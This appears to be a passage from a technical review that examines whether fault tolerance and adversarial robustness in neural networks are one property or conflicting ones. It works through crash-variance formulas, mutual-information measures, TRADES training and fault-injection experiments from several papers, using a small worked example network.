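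The overestimates multiply with depth. In the ℓ∞ norm, the bound for the example network is 1.5 times the true value after two weight matrices. If every further pair of matrices multiplied the overestimate by the same factor, the bound for a network with twenty matrices would be about 58 times the true value. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019), a later version of *Fatal Brain Damage*, raises the related problem that the norm of a trained weight matrix is rarely below 1, so the product of the norms grows exponentially with the number of layers.

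The bound also does not depend on which neurons are active at a particular input. At x = (1, 1, 1) the second hidden neuron is off, and a change of 0.1 can move y by at most 0.4, but the bound is still 1.5. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product of norms arguably the most popular bound for large networks, since it takes little computation, but says it can be far too conservative. One reason is that it covers any activation function with slopes between −1 and 1, while the slopes of ReLU and other common functions lie between 0 and 1.

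El Mhamdi and Guerraoui nevertheless prove that their own bound is tight. No smaller bound would hold in every case, because a worst case exists that comes arbitrarily close to theirs. In that case, the faulty neurons all have the largest outgoing weight, they all send the largest possible value, and their errors all push the output in the same direction. Few real networks come close to these conditions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues later described the bound as tight for a network with the fewest possible neurons, and called that assumption highly unlikely. The assumption also fits poorly with a theory of fault tolerance, since such a network has no neurons to spare.

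In the companion paper, *On the Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi and colleagues try to make the estimate more realistic for random crashes by replacing the largest weight in each layer with the average absolute weight. They prove that the resulting estimate bounds the expected error. (The 2019 work derives a sharper estimate of the crash error from the network's derivatives.) They also tested every possible set of crashes on random networks with four layers of four neurons. With ReLU neurons, the worst error over all inputs was about a hundred times the error from the worst crash at an average input. They conclude that the worst-case criterion is too strict for a designer who only needs the network to work under ordinary conditions.

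Their tests on trained networks were also small, because the number of combinations of crashed neurons grows so quickly. One network for reading handwritten digits had a single layer of 48 neurons. Measuring the effect of up to five crashes on all 60,000 images took about 10¹¹ runs and two months of computing. The average error stayed under the estimate, and networks trained with more dropout had smaller errors.

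Both 2017 papers recommend keeping weights small, since every factor in their bounds contains a weight. If the layer-zero argument is right, small weights should also help against altered inputs. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, is a standard way to keep them small.

### Information under attack

In a paper for a 2018 NeurIPS workshop on security in machine learning, Galloway and colleagues compared a network trained with weight decay to the same design trained without it. The task was to name the digit in the centre of each photograph from the Street View House Numbers collection. The network had four layers and about 181,000 weights, and they tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen images.

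They objected to the usual practice of reporting the error rate at one fixed attack strength. A safety-critical system should degrade gradually as faults become more severe, and for many kinds of fault. They therefore increased the strength of each attack step by step and measured how much the network's answer still revealed about the true digit.

Their measure is mutual information:

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

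Here Y is the true digit and T is the network's answer. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures in bits how uncertain someone is about the digit before seeing the answer. H(Y|T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Ten equally common digits would give an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Some digits are more common than others in this collection, so H(Y) is 3.2 bits, which is the most information the network's answers can give about the digit.

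Mutual information does not depend on whether the answers are right. A classifier that always gives the wrong one of two equally common classes has zero accuracy, but anyone who knows this can recover the true class by reversing its answers, so the answers convey one bit. A classifier that guesses at random is right half the time but conveys no information.

They measured the strength of a change by the signal-to-noise ratio, 20 log₁₀(1 + ‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂) decibels. A change one tenth as long as the image gives about 21 decibels, and one as long as the image gives 6, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The main attack took repeated gradient steps under an ℓ2 limit and had three versions. The first aimed for any wrong answer. The second aimed to turn each digit into the next one, with 9 becoming 0. The third aimed for each of the other nine digits in turn.

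| | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90% | 94% |
| Information on unaltered images | 2.50 bits | 2.75 bits |
| Largest fall under the "next digit" attack | about 0.50 bits | about 0.75 bits |

Under the "next digit" attack, accuracy fell to zero for both networks, but the information fell only partway and then rose to its maximum. At first the attack worked on only some images, so an answer of 4 could come from a 4 on which the attack had failed or a 3 on which it had succeeded. Once the attack worked on every image, an answer of 4 always came from an original 3. The information fell and rose more gradually in the network with weight decay.

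In the third version, however, the information fell to zero when the answers were completely scrambled, then rose to about 0.2 bits. By then the network never gave the original digit, so each answer ruled out one possibility. If the ten digits were equally common, ruling one out would provide log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits.

Both networks tolerated random Gaussian noise best. The information stayed level until the noise was very strong, and then fell to zero together with the accuracy. Rotations of up to 30 degrees and smooth deformations of the image gave results similar to those of the gradient attacks, and the weight-decay network again degraded more gradually.

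Galloway and colleagues also started from faint noise and altered it until each network classified it as a given digit with full confidence. The images made for the weight-decay network showed clear digits, while those made for the other network were mostly noise. The weight-decay network gave the noisy images an average margin of only 28% between its top two classes. The other network classified the clear digits with full confidence.

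These images are better evidence for weight decay than the headline figures are. By the rounded numbers in the table, information fell to a minimum of about 2.0 bits in both networks, so the smaller fall reflects a lower starting point. The later rise does not necessarily show that the network is behaving correctly. Galloway and colleagues argue that the altered image has by then become a genuine example of the new digit. Their pictures support this in many cases, but an invisible change that reliably made the network classify every 3 as a 4 would produce the same maximum, so the measure has to be interpreted together with the strength of the attack and the images.

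The experiment is also narrow. It compares two settings of one small network, which had an accuracy of about 90% when the best networks had reached 98.7% on the same data. Without weight decay, the gradients vanished before the attack reached full strength, which makes the two curves harder to compare at high attack strengths.

### Whether one remedy serves both kinds of fault

The layer-zero view gives the two fields a common vocabulary and lets a proof about one layer carry over to another. Its requirement that networks degrade gradually is also a useful correction to leaderboards that test a single budget, since two networks with the same score at 8/255 may behave very differently at 12/255. But calling two things faults does not show that the same remedy works for both. Galloway and colleagues altered only inputs and did not break any neurons, so their results cannot show whether weight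 decay also helped with internal faults.

A small change to the example network shows how the two properties can come apart. Double the weights leading into the second hidden neuron and halve the weight leading out of it:

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 6x₃)

y = h₁ − h₂

The rewritten network gives the same output as the original for every input, so it has the same input Jacobian and the same adversarial examples. Suppose that the second neuron becomes Byzantine and can send at most 2. At x = (1, 1, 0.5), it can lower y from 0.5 to −2.5 in the original network, but only to −0.5 in the rewritten one. The rewritten network therefore tolerates this internal fault much better, with no change in adversarial robustness.

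The rewriting also raises the product of the matrix norms from 15 to 20 without changing the function. A larger bound therefore does not always mean a more fragile network, even at layer zero.

Experiments on larger networks also suggest this separation. In 2022, *Mind the Scaling Factors* reported that adversarially trained image classifiers failed more often under hardware errors than ordinary ones did. Adversarial training protected layer zero but left the later layers more vulnerable to these errors. The proposed remedy was again weight decay, which made an adversarially trained network 25% more resilient to flipped bits without reducing its resistance to attack. Keeping weights small may therefore be one of the few measures that help with both kinds of fault, but this does not follow from the layer-zero argument.

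## The view that one derivative governs both crashes and attacks

The 2017 bounds on the damage from a fault multiply weights together and are far too high for most real networks. In *Fatal Brain Damage* (February 2019), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin used the network's derivatives instead. Their formula for the error from random crashes contains the same input gradient that an attacker follows, and they concluded that fault tolerance and adversarial robustness are aspects of one property. They supported this with two propositions, one that bounds the damage from a malicious component by the damage from random crashes and another that does the reverse.

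### The crash error as a sum over inputs

Suppose each of a network's n inputs crashes independently with a small probability p. Let Δ be the crash error, the output with crashes minus the output without them. Computing its mean and variance exactly would require summing over all 2ⁿ combinations of crashed and working inputs, about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel image. Two approximations reduce this sum to one term per input.

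One is to ignore simultaneous crashes. The chance that input i crashes alone is about p, while the chance that two given inputs crash together is p². If dᵢ is the change in the output when only input i crashes, then

mean of Δ ≈ p Σ dᵢ

variance of Δ ≈ p Σ dᵢ²

The variance is the average of Δ² minus the square of the mean. That square is of order p², so it drops out as well.

The other approximation is to linearise. A crash changes input i by −xᵢ, so to first order dᵢ ≈ −gᵢxᵢ, where g is the input gradient. This gives

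mean of Δ ≈ −p Σ gᵢxᵢ

variance of Δ ≈ p Σ (gᵢxᵢ)²

One backward pass computes every gᵢ, so the calculation takes about as long as running the network. The variance is usually more useful than the mean, which can be zero even in a very fragile network if half the possible crashes raise the output and half lower it. The variance adds up squared effects, which cannot cancel.

The formula also covers crashes in a hidden layer if that layer's outputs replace the inputs and the derivatives of y with respect to those outputs replace g. In the example network at x = (1, 1, 0.5), the hidden outputs are 1.5 and 0.5 and the derivatives are 1 and −2. The formula gives crash errors of −1.5 and +1, which match the exact values from the first section, and a variance of (2.25 + 1)p = 3.25p. When several layers can fail, their means and variances add up, to lowest order in p. El-Mhamdi and colleagues checked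 this on a random four-layer network and found the sum was off by only a few per cent.

However, the derivatives at a hidden layer are distinct from the input Jacobian, and the two can differ greatly in size. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a network whose first half applies a very steep transformation and whose second half undoes it. The whole network is smooth, but an error between the halves can do a lot of damage. Strictly, the same derivative appears in the formulas for crashes and attacks only when the crashes are in the input.

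### Crashes in the example network

The gradient at x = (1, 1, 0.5) is (0, −3, 7). The table compares the linear prediction with the actual result of setting each input to zero.

| | Linear formula | Actual single crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of x₁ | 0 | −0.5 |
| Crash of x₂ | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| Crash of x₃ | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Mean of Δ | −0.5p | −2.0p |
| Variance of Δ | 21.25p | 16.5p |

The formula overestimates the variance by 29% and underestimates the size of the mean by a factor of four. Ignoring simultaneous crashes causes much smaller errors. At p = 0.01, calculating over all eight combinations gives a mean of −0.0199 and a variance of 0.162, while counting only single crashes gives −0.0200 and 0.165.

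The linear step fails because a crash is not a small change. The derivative of y with respect to x₁ is zero at x₁ = 1, because the effects of x₁ through the two hidden neurons cancel there. As x₁ falls towards zero, the second neuron switches off at 0.5 and the first at 0.25, and between those points y falls from 0.5 to 0. When x₂ crashes, the second neuron switches off halfway, and y then rises more slowly than the formula predicts. The prediction for x₃ is exact because neither neuron switches off.

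An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 stays inside the region where this network is linear. A crash sets one input to zero, which here changes it by 0.5 or 1 and can take the network outside that region. The same gradient can therefore predict the effect of the attack exactly but give a poor estimate of the effect of the crash.

### Bounding a malicious input by the crash variance

Propositions 5 and 6 of *Fatal Brain Damage* concern a single Byzantine input. If that input can change by at most ε, then to first order it can move the output by at most ε|gᵢ|. Proposition 5 bounds this error by the crash variance, V. The reasoning is short. V/p is a sum of squares, so no single square exceeds the total. This means that |gᵢxᵢ| ≤ √(V/p), and dividing by |xᵢ| gives

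ε|gᵢ| ≤ (ε / |xᵢ|) √(V/p)

In the example network, √(V/p) is √21.25, or about 4.6. For the third input, whose value is 0.5, the bound is 9.2ε and the true effect is 7ε.

Proposition 6 goes the other way. Suppose that no single input, changed by ε, can move the output by more than E. Every |gᵢ| is then at most E/ε, and

V ≤ p (E/ε)² Σ xᵢ²

Here E/ε is 7 and the squared inputs add up to 2.25, so the bound on the variance is about 110p, compared with 21.25p from the linear formula.

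These results are a reasonable argument for treating the two properties together. Training a network to have a small crash variance also limits what any one malicious input can do, provided the input's value is not too close to zero. The crash variance is also easier to measure than adversarial robustness, because V can be computed without searching for the worst case.

### Attacks that change many inputs

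*Fatal Brain Damage* acknowledges that its bounds cover only one coordinate at a time. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) note in *SparseFool* that most attacks change many of an image's pixels. Other attacks change only a few pixels, but Croce and Hein (2019) write in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* that these typically change each pixel by a large amount. The propositions fit neither kind well, because the first involves many coordinates and the second may go beyond the range of the linear approximation.

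The difference grows with the number of inputs. Take a linear network with n inputs, all equal to 1, and weights of +1/√n or −1/√n. Its crash variance is close to p for every n, because the n squared weights are each 1/n and add up to 1. Changing one input by ε moves the output by ε/√n, while an attacker who changes every input by ε can move it by ε√n. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, these movements are 0.018ε and 55ε. A bound on the effect of changing one input therefore still allows an attack on all the inputs to have 3,072 times that effect.

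A crash doesn't change an input that is already zero, so that input adds nothing to V, but an attacker can still raise it. An all-black image, with every pixel at zero, has zero crash variance in every network, however large the gradient. MNIST digits come close to this case, since most of each image is blank. Proposition 5 gives no limit for a blank pixel, because its bound divides by xᵢ.

A crash weights each derivative by the value of the input, unlike an attack, so the crash variance depends on which value the designer represents by zero. Suppose an engineer stores the third input of the example network as x₃ + 1 and adjusts the biases to compensate. The network makes the same decisions, its gradient is still (0, −3, 7), and the best attack within any budget is unchanged. But a crash of the third input now changes the stored value from 1.5 to 0 and lowers y by 10.5 instead of 3.5. The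 linear crash variance rises from 21.25p to about 119p. Image classifiers often subtract the average brightness from each pixel before the first layer, which changes the crash variance in the same way without making the image easier or harder to attack.

### A bound on the full attack

A defender of the view can extend Proposition 5 to an attack on every input at once, provided that none of them is zero. An ℓ∞ attack moves the output by ε‖g‖₁ to first order. Each |gᵢ| equals |gᵢxᵢ| × 1/|xᵢ|. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the product of the two lists' ℓ2 norms, so

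ε‖g‖₁ ≤ ε √(V/p) × √(Σ 1/xᵢ²)

In the example network, the last sum is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so the bound is √(21.25 × 6) ≈ 11.3 per unit of ε, compared with a true value of 10. The bound is exact for the linear network with n equal inputs, where both sides are ε√n. This bound is a much stronger reply than the original propositions because it covers the attacks that researchers use.

A single nearly black pixel can make the bound useless, because a pixel one brightness level above black has the value 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which raises the last factor to at least 255. The bound also needs V from the linear formula rather than from observed crashes. With the actual single-crash variance of 16.5p, it would come to √(16.5 × 6) = 9.95, which is below the true 10 and therefore invalid. An engineer therefore cannot rely on a guarantee against attacks calculated from the variance measured when a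 chip's inputs are crashed.

The reverse implication holds even when some inputs are zero. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1, then V ≤ p‖g‖₁², which here gives 100p. A network that resists small ℓ∞ attacks because its gradient is small will therefore also have a small linear crash variance at its inputs. A small crash variance, however, implies a small gradient only when no input is close to zero. Both implications apply only to crashes in the input and only under the linear approximation.

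### Tests of the formula and the link with dropout

Both versions of the paper test the crash formula on small networks. One set of networks had about 50 sigmoid neurons and predicted house prices from the Boston Housing data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared four estimates of the crash error:

- the product of the matrix norms
- a product of the weight matrices with every weight replaced by its absolute value
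- the derivative formula
- the result of actually crashing each neuron in turn, which corresponds to the 16.5p in the example

They tested the estimates against simulations that sampled from about a million possible combinations of crashes. Only the last two estimates gave useful predictions. Crashing each neuron in turn was always more accurate than the formula, as in the example network, but it requires a separate run for every neuron.

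The best-known result comes from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who trained networks of about 100 sigmoid neurons on MNIST at ten dropout rates from 0 to 6%, then crashed first-layer neurons with a probability of 5%. Dropout exposes a network during training to the same kind of crash it will later undergo, and dropout at about the same rate as the later crashes made the networks more robust to them. The experiment tested whether each estimate could rank the networks by dropout rate.

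| Measure | Pairs of networks in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Crash variance from the derivative formula | 3.6% |
| Measured average error with crashes | 5.6% |
| Mean error from the product of norms | 24.8% |
| Variance from the product of norms | 31.7% |
| Mean error from the derivative formula | 40.8% |

Guessing would put about half the pairs in the wrong order. The variance formula did slightly better than the measured error and far better than the products of norms. This is good evidence that the formula captures what dropout changes, but less direct evidence about faults, because the test defined the correct order by dropout rate rather than by measured fault tolerance.

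The mean error may have given a poor result because it is small in every trained network, and so differs little between networks with more and less dropout. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, once training has brought the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to zero, random crashes leave the average loss unchanged to first order. The proof uses an identity between derivatives with respect to weights and inputs. The result also supports the old claim that trained networks degrade gracefully, but only on average over many inputs and crashes.

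The variance can also serve as a training penalty. In this use it adds

λ Σ (∂L/∂hᵢ × hᵢ)²

to the loss L, where hᵢ is the output of neuron i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that networks trained in this way were about as resilient to crashes as networks trained with dropout. The algebra gives a reason to expect this. For a squared-error loss (y − t)² with target t, the average loss under dropout is

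(y − t)² + 2(y − t) × mean of Δ + mean of Δ²

To lowest order in p, the last term is the crash variance. Dropout thus penalises this variance by sampling crashes, while the new penalty calculates it. The middle term disappears when the network fits the target exactly. Scaling up the surviving neurons to keep each average signal unchanged also removes it, to first order.

None of these tests shows whether a network with a smaller crash variance is harder to attack, and neither version of the paper reports an adversarial attack. *Code for the paper "Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit"*, the software released with the later version, includes notebooks on the adversarial robustness of networks trained with the variance penalty, but the paper gives no results from them. The experiments support the formula as a predictor of crash damage, but the link to attacks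 rests on the propositions.

### The September 2019 version

In September 2019 El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Volodin, now joined by Andrei Kucharavy, released a revised version titled *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*. Its main subject is when the crash formula can be trusted. It omits the two propositions about Byzantine inputs, and the results now numbered 5 and 6 are a probability guarantee and the theorem about average loss after training.

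The new version calls a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that crashes raise the loss by ε or more is at most δ. (This ε limits a change in the loss, not in the input.) Such a probability is hard to compute exactly, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that even approximating the average error is NP-hard in general. Their proof is a reduction from the subset-sum problem, a known hard problem that asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to zero. A small network can take the integers as inputs and output 1 if they add up to zero and 0 otherwise. Each pattern of crashes removes some integers from the sum. If the full list does not add up to zero, the average error is above zero only if some subset does, leaving aside the case in which every input crashes. Anyone who could compute the average error quickly could therefore solve the subset-sum problem quickly.

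They avoid this problem by considering only networks in which crashes are rare and no neuron matters much. They assume a crash probability of about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, based on neuromorphic hardware, and layers of at least about 100 neurons, so crashes seldom remove much of a layer. For example, if 100 neurons have equal total weights and each crashes with probability 0.001, their Proposition 3 implies that the chance of losing 5% or more of the layer's weight is at most about 4 in 10 million.

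#### The continuous limit

The third assumption, which gives the paper its title, is that as a layer becomes wider, its neurons approach a continuous pattern in which neighbours compute similar functions. Extra neurons then refine this pattern instead of adding new features. Each neuron's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the width of the layer, and the second derivatives shrink in proportion to 1/n². The main theorem states that the mean and variance of the crash error then equal the linear formulas plus small remainders. The variance is a sum of n terms of order 1/n², so it falls in proportion to 1/n. The mean does not fall as the layer widens, because its n terms are of order 1/n.

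In the example network, each input can be replaced by 100 copies, each with a hundredth of the original weight. A single crash then changes the average of the copies by only 1%, so no hidden neuron switches off and the linear formula predicts the resulting error exactly. The variance given by the formula falls from 21.25p to 0.2125p. At p = 0.01, the typical crash error drops from about 0.41 to about 0.05.

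The copies do not protect the network against an attack. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can change all 100 copies of each input by 0.1 and still lower y from 0.5 to −0.5. The copies reduce the crash variance by a factor of 100, but the Cauchy–Schwarz bound stays at 11.3 because the sum of 1/xᵢ² grows by the same factor. Redundancy of this kind makes the crash formula accurate and improves tolerance of crashes without improving resistance to attacks.

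#### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem requires smooth activation functions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that the Taylor expansion behind it fails for ReLU, but say the expansion often works in practice because few neurons are close to the switching point. They limit the guarantee to widths between 1/p and 1/p², or 1,000 to a million neurons per layer when p = 0.001.

Ordinary training does not necessarily produce the continuous pattern either. In the paper's MNIST networks, the derivatives shrank too slowly for the theorem to apply. With added penalties that made neighbouring neurons more alike, the derivatives shrank at the predicted rates, but accuracy fell from 98% to 90%. That is a large drop on an easy task, although it may be due to these particular penalties, since the paper proves that continuous networks can in principle approximate the same functions as ordinary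 ones. Networks trained on Boston Housing had the required property without any penalty.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also tried the formula on VGG16, an image classifier with more than 100 million weights, and report that it correctly predicted the magnitude of the crash error. They compared VGG16 with the similar VGG19 and the much smaller MobileNet on one image, with a 1% crash probability at every layer. The variance was about 15,000 times larger for MobileNet than for VGG16. This agrees with the prediction that wider layers are safer, but it is weak evidence for the rate of 1/n, because the comparison covers only three networks and one image, and MobileNet also has about four times as many layers in which faults can occur. Better evidence comes from MNIST networks of different widths, trained with the smoothness penalties, in which the variance fell in proportion to 1/n.

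The paper turns the variance into a guarantee with Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean. If the allowed rise in the loss exceeds the mean rise by t, the probability that the loss rises more than allowed is at most the variance divided by t². Making this probability very small with a single network would take very many neurons. The paper's algorithm therefore widens the network only until the probability is below one third, then builds several copies and takes the median of their outputs. If the copies fail independently, the probability that the median is badly wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies. For MNIST, with an allowed rise in the loss of 0.009 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, the algorithm gave a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 20 copies.

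#### Adversarial examples as the worst case

In this version, El-Mhamdi and colleagues instead cite adversarial examples as evidence that small worst-case perturbations exist. They argue that bounds designed for such perturbations are too pessimistic for random failures, which they consider the most realistic model of hardware faults. On a web page introducing the paper, they call fault tolerance and adversarial examples related but "quite different" problems. For faults in the input, they say, fault tolerance concerns the average output, E[y(x + δ)], over random changes δ, while an adversarial example is the change that maximises the loss.

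This is easier to defend than the February claim. For example, if a system takes the median output of 20 copies of a network, independent crashes rarely damage most of the copies at once, so the median is usually close to the correct output. But an adversarial example fools every copy, because they all receive the same input and compute the same function, so the median is wrong too.

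## The view that adversarial training makes networks less fault tolerant

Redundant copies improve fault tolerance without changing adversarial robustness, but some researchers go further and argue that the two properties conflict. They claim that adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks, makes a network less able to withstand faults in its own weights. The effect mostly has the same direction across experiments, but its size varies. The first experiment relied mainly on a measure that involves no faults.

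### TRADES and the train-test gap

Duddu and colleagues released their experiments in 2019 and revised them in 2020. They used a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises the sum of two terms:

loss on the unaltered input + max KL(p(x), p(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues compares the output for the attacked input with the correct label, whereas TRADES compares it with the network's output for the unaltered input.

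In the example network at x = (1, 1, 0.5), the probability of class A is 0.62, and the worst ℓ∞ change of size 0.1 lowers it to 0.38. If A is the correct class, the first term of the TRADES loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47 and the second is 0.12, for a total of about 0.60. The loss on the attacked input alone, which Mądry and colleagues minimise, is −log 0.38 = 0.97.

Duddu and colleagues compared TRADES with ordinary training and with Tikhonov regularisation, which here means weight decay. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

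| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.50% | 86.24% | 9.26 |
| Tikhonov | 89.19% | 82.24% | 6.95 |
| TRADES, budget 2/255 | 90.12% | 81.93% | 8.19 |
| TRADES, budget 4/255 | 91.02% | 80.05% | 10.97 |
| TRADES, budget 8/255 | 93.26% | 76.04% | 17.22 |

They measure fault tolerance by the last column, training accuracy minus test accuracy, and take a larger gap to mean less tolerance. Their main evidence that adversarial training reduces fault tolerance is the gap of 17.22 points.

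Even on this measure, the result depends on the budget. At a budget of 2/255, the gap is smaller than with ordinary training, so mild adversarial training would count as an improvement. The effect also nearly disappears on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. There the gap rose from 8.60 to 8.83 points in a fully connected network and from 8.01 to 8.86 in a convolutional one.

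The large gap on CIFAR-10 also has a simpler explanation. Compared with ordinary training, TRADES at 8/255 lowered training accuracy by about 2 points and test accuracy by about 10. Treating the gap as a loss of fault tolerance therefore counts the drop in test accuracy that adversarial training usually causes a second time.

### The gap as a stand-in for fault tolerance

The measure is based on the idea that an overfitted network depends heavily on a few large weights, so losing one of them does a lot of damage, while a network that generalises well depends on its weights more evenly. The evidence comes from an earlier paper, *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, in which Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019) trained the same design with and without regularisation and then set parts of each network to zero.

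| Fault | Accuracy with regularisation | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of weights | 84.78% | 54.49% |
| 50% of convolutional filters | 79.90% | 51.43% |
| 60% of neurons | 93.46% | 69.08% |

This is good evidence that regularisation helps a network tolerate faults, but much weaker evidence that the gap predicts how well it will tolerate them. Other results in the same paper count against the gap as a predictor. Duddu, Rao and Balas also compared Tikhonov regularisation with Lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. In each of four network designs, the gaps under the two penalties differed by at most about 1.5 points. Yet when 68% of the hidden neurons crashed, accuracy fell by 38.29 points with Lasso and 9.92 with Tikhonov.

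A network can also have a small gap because it is bad at its task. One that guesses at random has a gap of about zero, since faults don't lower its accuracy. In the 2019 tests, the strongest Tikhonov penalty shrank the gap from 9.70 points to 0.83, but test accuracy fell from 88.90% to 65.74%.

The same problem affects a second claim by Duddu and colleagues, that differential privacy improves fault tolerance. Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients so that the network reveals little about any one training example. On FashionMNIST, the strictest privacy setting reduced the gap from 7.14 points to 0.75, but it also reduced test accuracy from 89.92% to 76.09%. Duddu and colleagues also present a theorem as a guarantee of fault tolerance. It bounds the gap by e^ε − 1 + δ, where ε and δ are here the privacy parameters. At the strictest setting, ε = 0.49, the bound is about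 63 points. At the next, ε = 2.97, it is far above 100 points, which the gap cannot exceed anyway. They did not simulate any faults in these networks.

They also tested random input noise on a toy problem, separating two rings of points, to argue that a little noise helps and a lot hurts. A little noise reduced the gap from 24.3 to 22.9 percentage points. The reported percentages are consistent with 30 training points and 70 test points. If so, the improvement comes from classifying one more test point correctly.

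### The spread of the weights and the fault simulation

Duddu and colleagues give two further pieces of evidence. One is the standard deviation of the weights, on the theory that a wide spread means a few weights matter too much. It was 0.125 for TRADES and 0.032 for the Tikhonov network on CIFAR-10, and 0.179 and 0.024 on FashionMNIST. They extend the conclusion to ordinary networks but don't report the standard deviation for one. Since Tikhonov regularisation shrinks weights directly, a network trained without it would probably have a wider spread whether or not it was trained on adversarial examples.

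The spread of the weights is also a poor guide to the damage from setting weights to zero. Doubling the weights into the example network's second hidden neuron and halving the weight out of it, as in an earlier section, raises the standard deviation of the eight weights from 1.66 to 2.55. Yet setting any given weight to zero changes y by the same amount in both versions.

The other evidence is a simulation of faults, which addresses the question much more directly. When Duddu and colleagues raised the share of zeroed parameters from 50% to 90%, the TRADES network lost 26.93 points of accuracy and the Tikhonov network lost 1.14. However, the comparison did not include an ordinary network. Regularisation already improved fault tolerance in the tests by Duddu, Rao and Balas, so the difference may reflect only the benefit of weight decay rather than any harm from TRADES. The range also starts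 with half the parameters zeroed, far more damage than most hardware suffers.

Duddu and colleagues chose the Tikhonov network as a baseline because of an older result that training with small random input noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation. In a deep network, however, this regularisation is not weight decay. With a squared-error loss and noise of variance σ² on each input, the average loss rises by about σ²‖g‖², where g is the input gradient, as long as no neuron switches on or off. This penalises the input gradient instead of the weights. In the example network, the rewriting leaves ‖g‖² at 58 but raises the sum of the squared weights from 22 to 52. A network trained with weight decay is therefore not the random-noise counterpart of one trained with TRADES.

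### Zeroed weights in a small convolutional network

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Manali Dangarikar and Cory Merkel, August 2026) provides the missing comparison with ordinary training. Their network classifies MNIST digits with three convolutional layers and an output layer. Ordinary training took ten passes through the data, with weight decay. Adversarial training added five more passes, in which half the loss came from unaltered digits and half from digits attacked with 40 gradient steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They then set an increasing share of the weights, chosen at random, to zero, up to 80%, and repeated the experiment five times.

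The two kinds of network had similar accuracy on unaltered digits until about 20% of the weights were zero. Beyond that point, the adversarially trained networks lost accuracy sooner. Their average accuracy fell from 98.35% without faults to 70.41% with 40% of the weights at zero, and to 11.80%, little better than guessing, with 80% at zero.

The 70.41% accuracy is the mean of five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points. At least one run must have ended below 50%, because five accuracies of 50% or more could not have both that mean and that spread. The standard error is about 14 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 32% to 100%. Dangarikar and Merkel advise reading the results as showing the direction of the effect rather than its precise size.

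Dangarikar and Merkel's pruning tests also suggest how much the results can vary by chance. They removed the smallest weights, then retrained the network to recover its accuracy. With 40% of the remaining weights set to zero, adversarially trained networks that had been pruned by 40% kept an average accuracy of 93.60%, 23 points more than unpruned ones. They conclude that pruning has no consistent effect. If they are right, five runs can produce a 23-point difference by chance, so more runs are also needed to test whether the difference between adversarial and ordinary training at the same fault rate is due to chance.

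There is also little sign of a conflict at realistic fault rates. The two curves had barely separated even at a fault rate of 20%, far above the crash probabilities that El-Mhamdi and colleagues assumed. Besides the attacks, the networks also differed by five extra passes of training.

### Worst-case changes to the weights

Dangarikar and Merkel cite one earlier study, *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* by Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), as having found the same conflict in fully connected networks. Tsai's group trained networks with layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons on MNIST, then attacked the input and the weights together. At each of 100 steps, the attack moved every pixel and every weight slightly in the direction that raised the loss, with one limit for the pixels and another for the weights.

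The network trained on adversarial inputs was less robust to changes in its weights than the ordinary network. Training against weight changes made a network only slightly more robust to altered inputs. When Tsai and colleagues combined adversarial training with a penalty for sensitivity to weight changes, their overall score for both kinds of attack rose by about 24%, so the conflict they found was at least partly avoidable.

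However, the experiment used these weight changes because they were chosen to do as much harm as possible, so it is better evidence about an attacker with access to the memory than about a worn-out chip. Random errors in many weights partly cancel out, so one network could do worse than another against the chosen errors but no worse against random ones.

The limit on the weight changes was also an absolute amount, so the comparison depends on how large the weights are after each training method. In the example network, a worst-case change of 0.1 to every weight moves y by about 0.95 to first order. In the rewritten version, which computes the same function, the same size of change moves y by about 0.75.

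### Larger networks

The most thorough comparison concerns analog chips. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, simulated crossbars, which are grids of memory devices that store each weight as an electrical conductance. Voltages applied to the rows produce currents that add up in the columns to give the weighted sums. Resistance in the wires and irregularities in the devices make these sums inexact. The average error was 14% in a 32 × 32 grid and 26% in a 64 × 64 grid.

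Tao and colleagues used 10-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 20-layer ones on CIFAR-100, each in a narrow version and one four times as wide. They trained each design once normally and four times adversarially, with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. This gave them 16 adversarially trained networks and four ordinary ones, far more than in the other studies.

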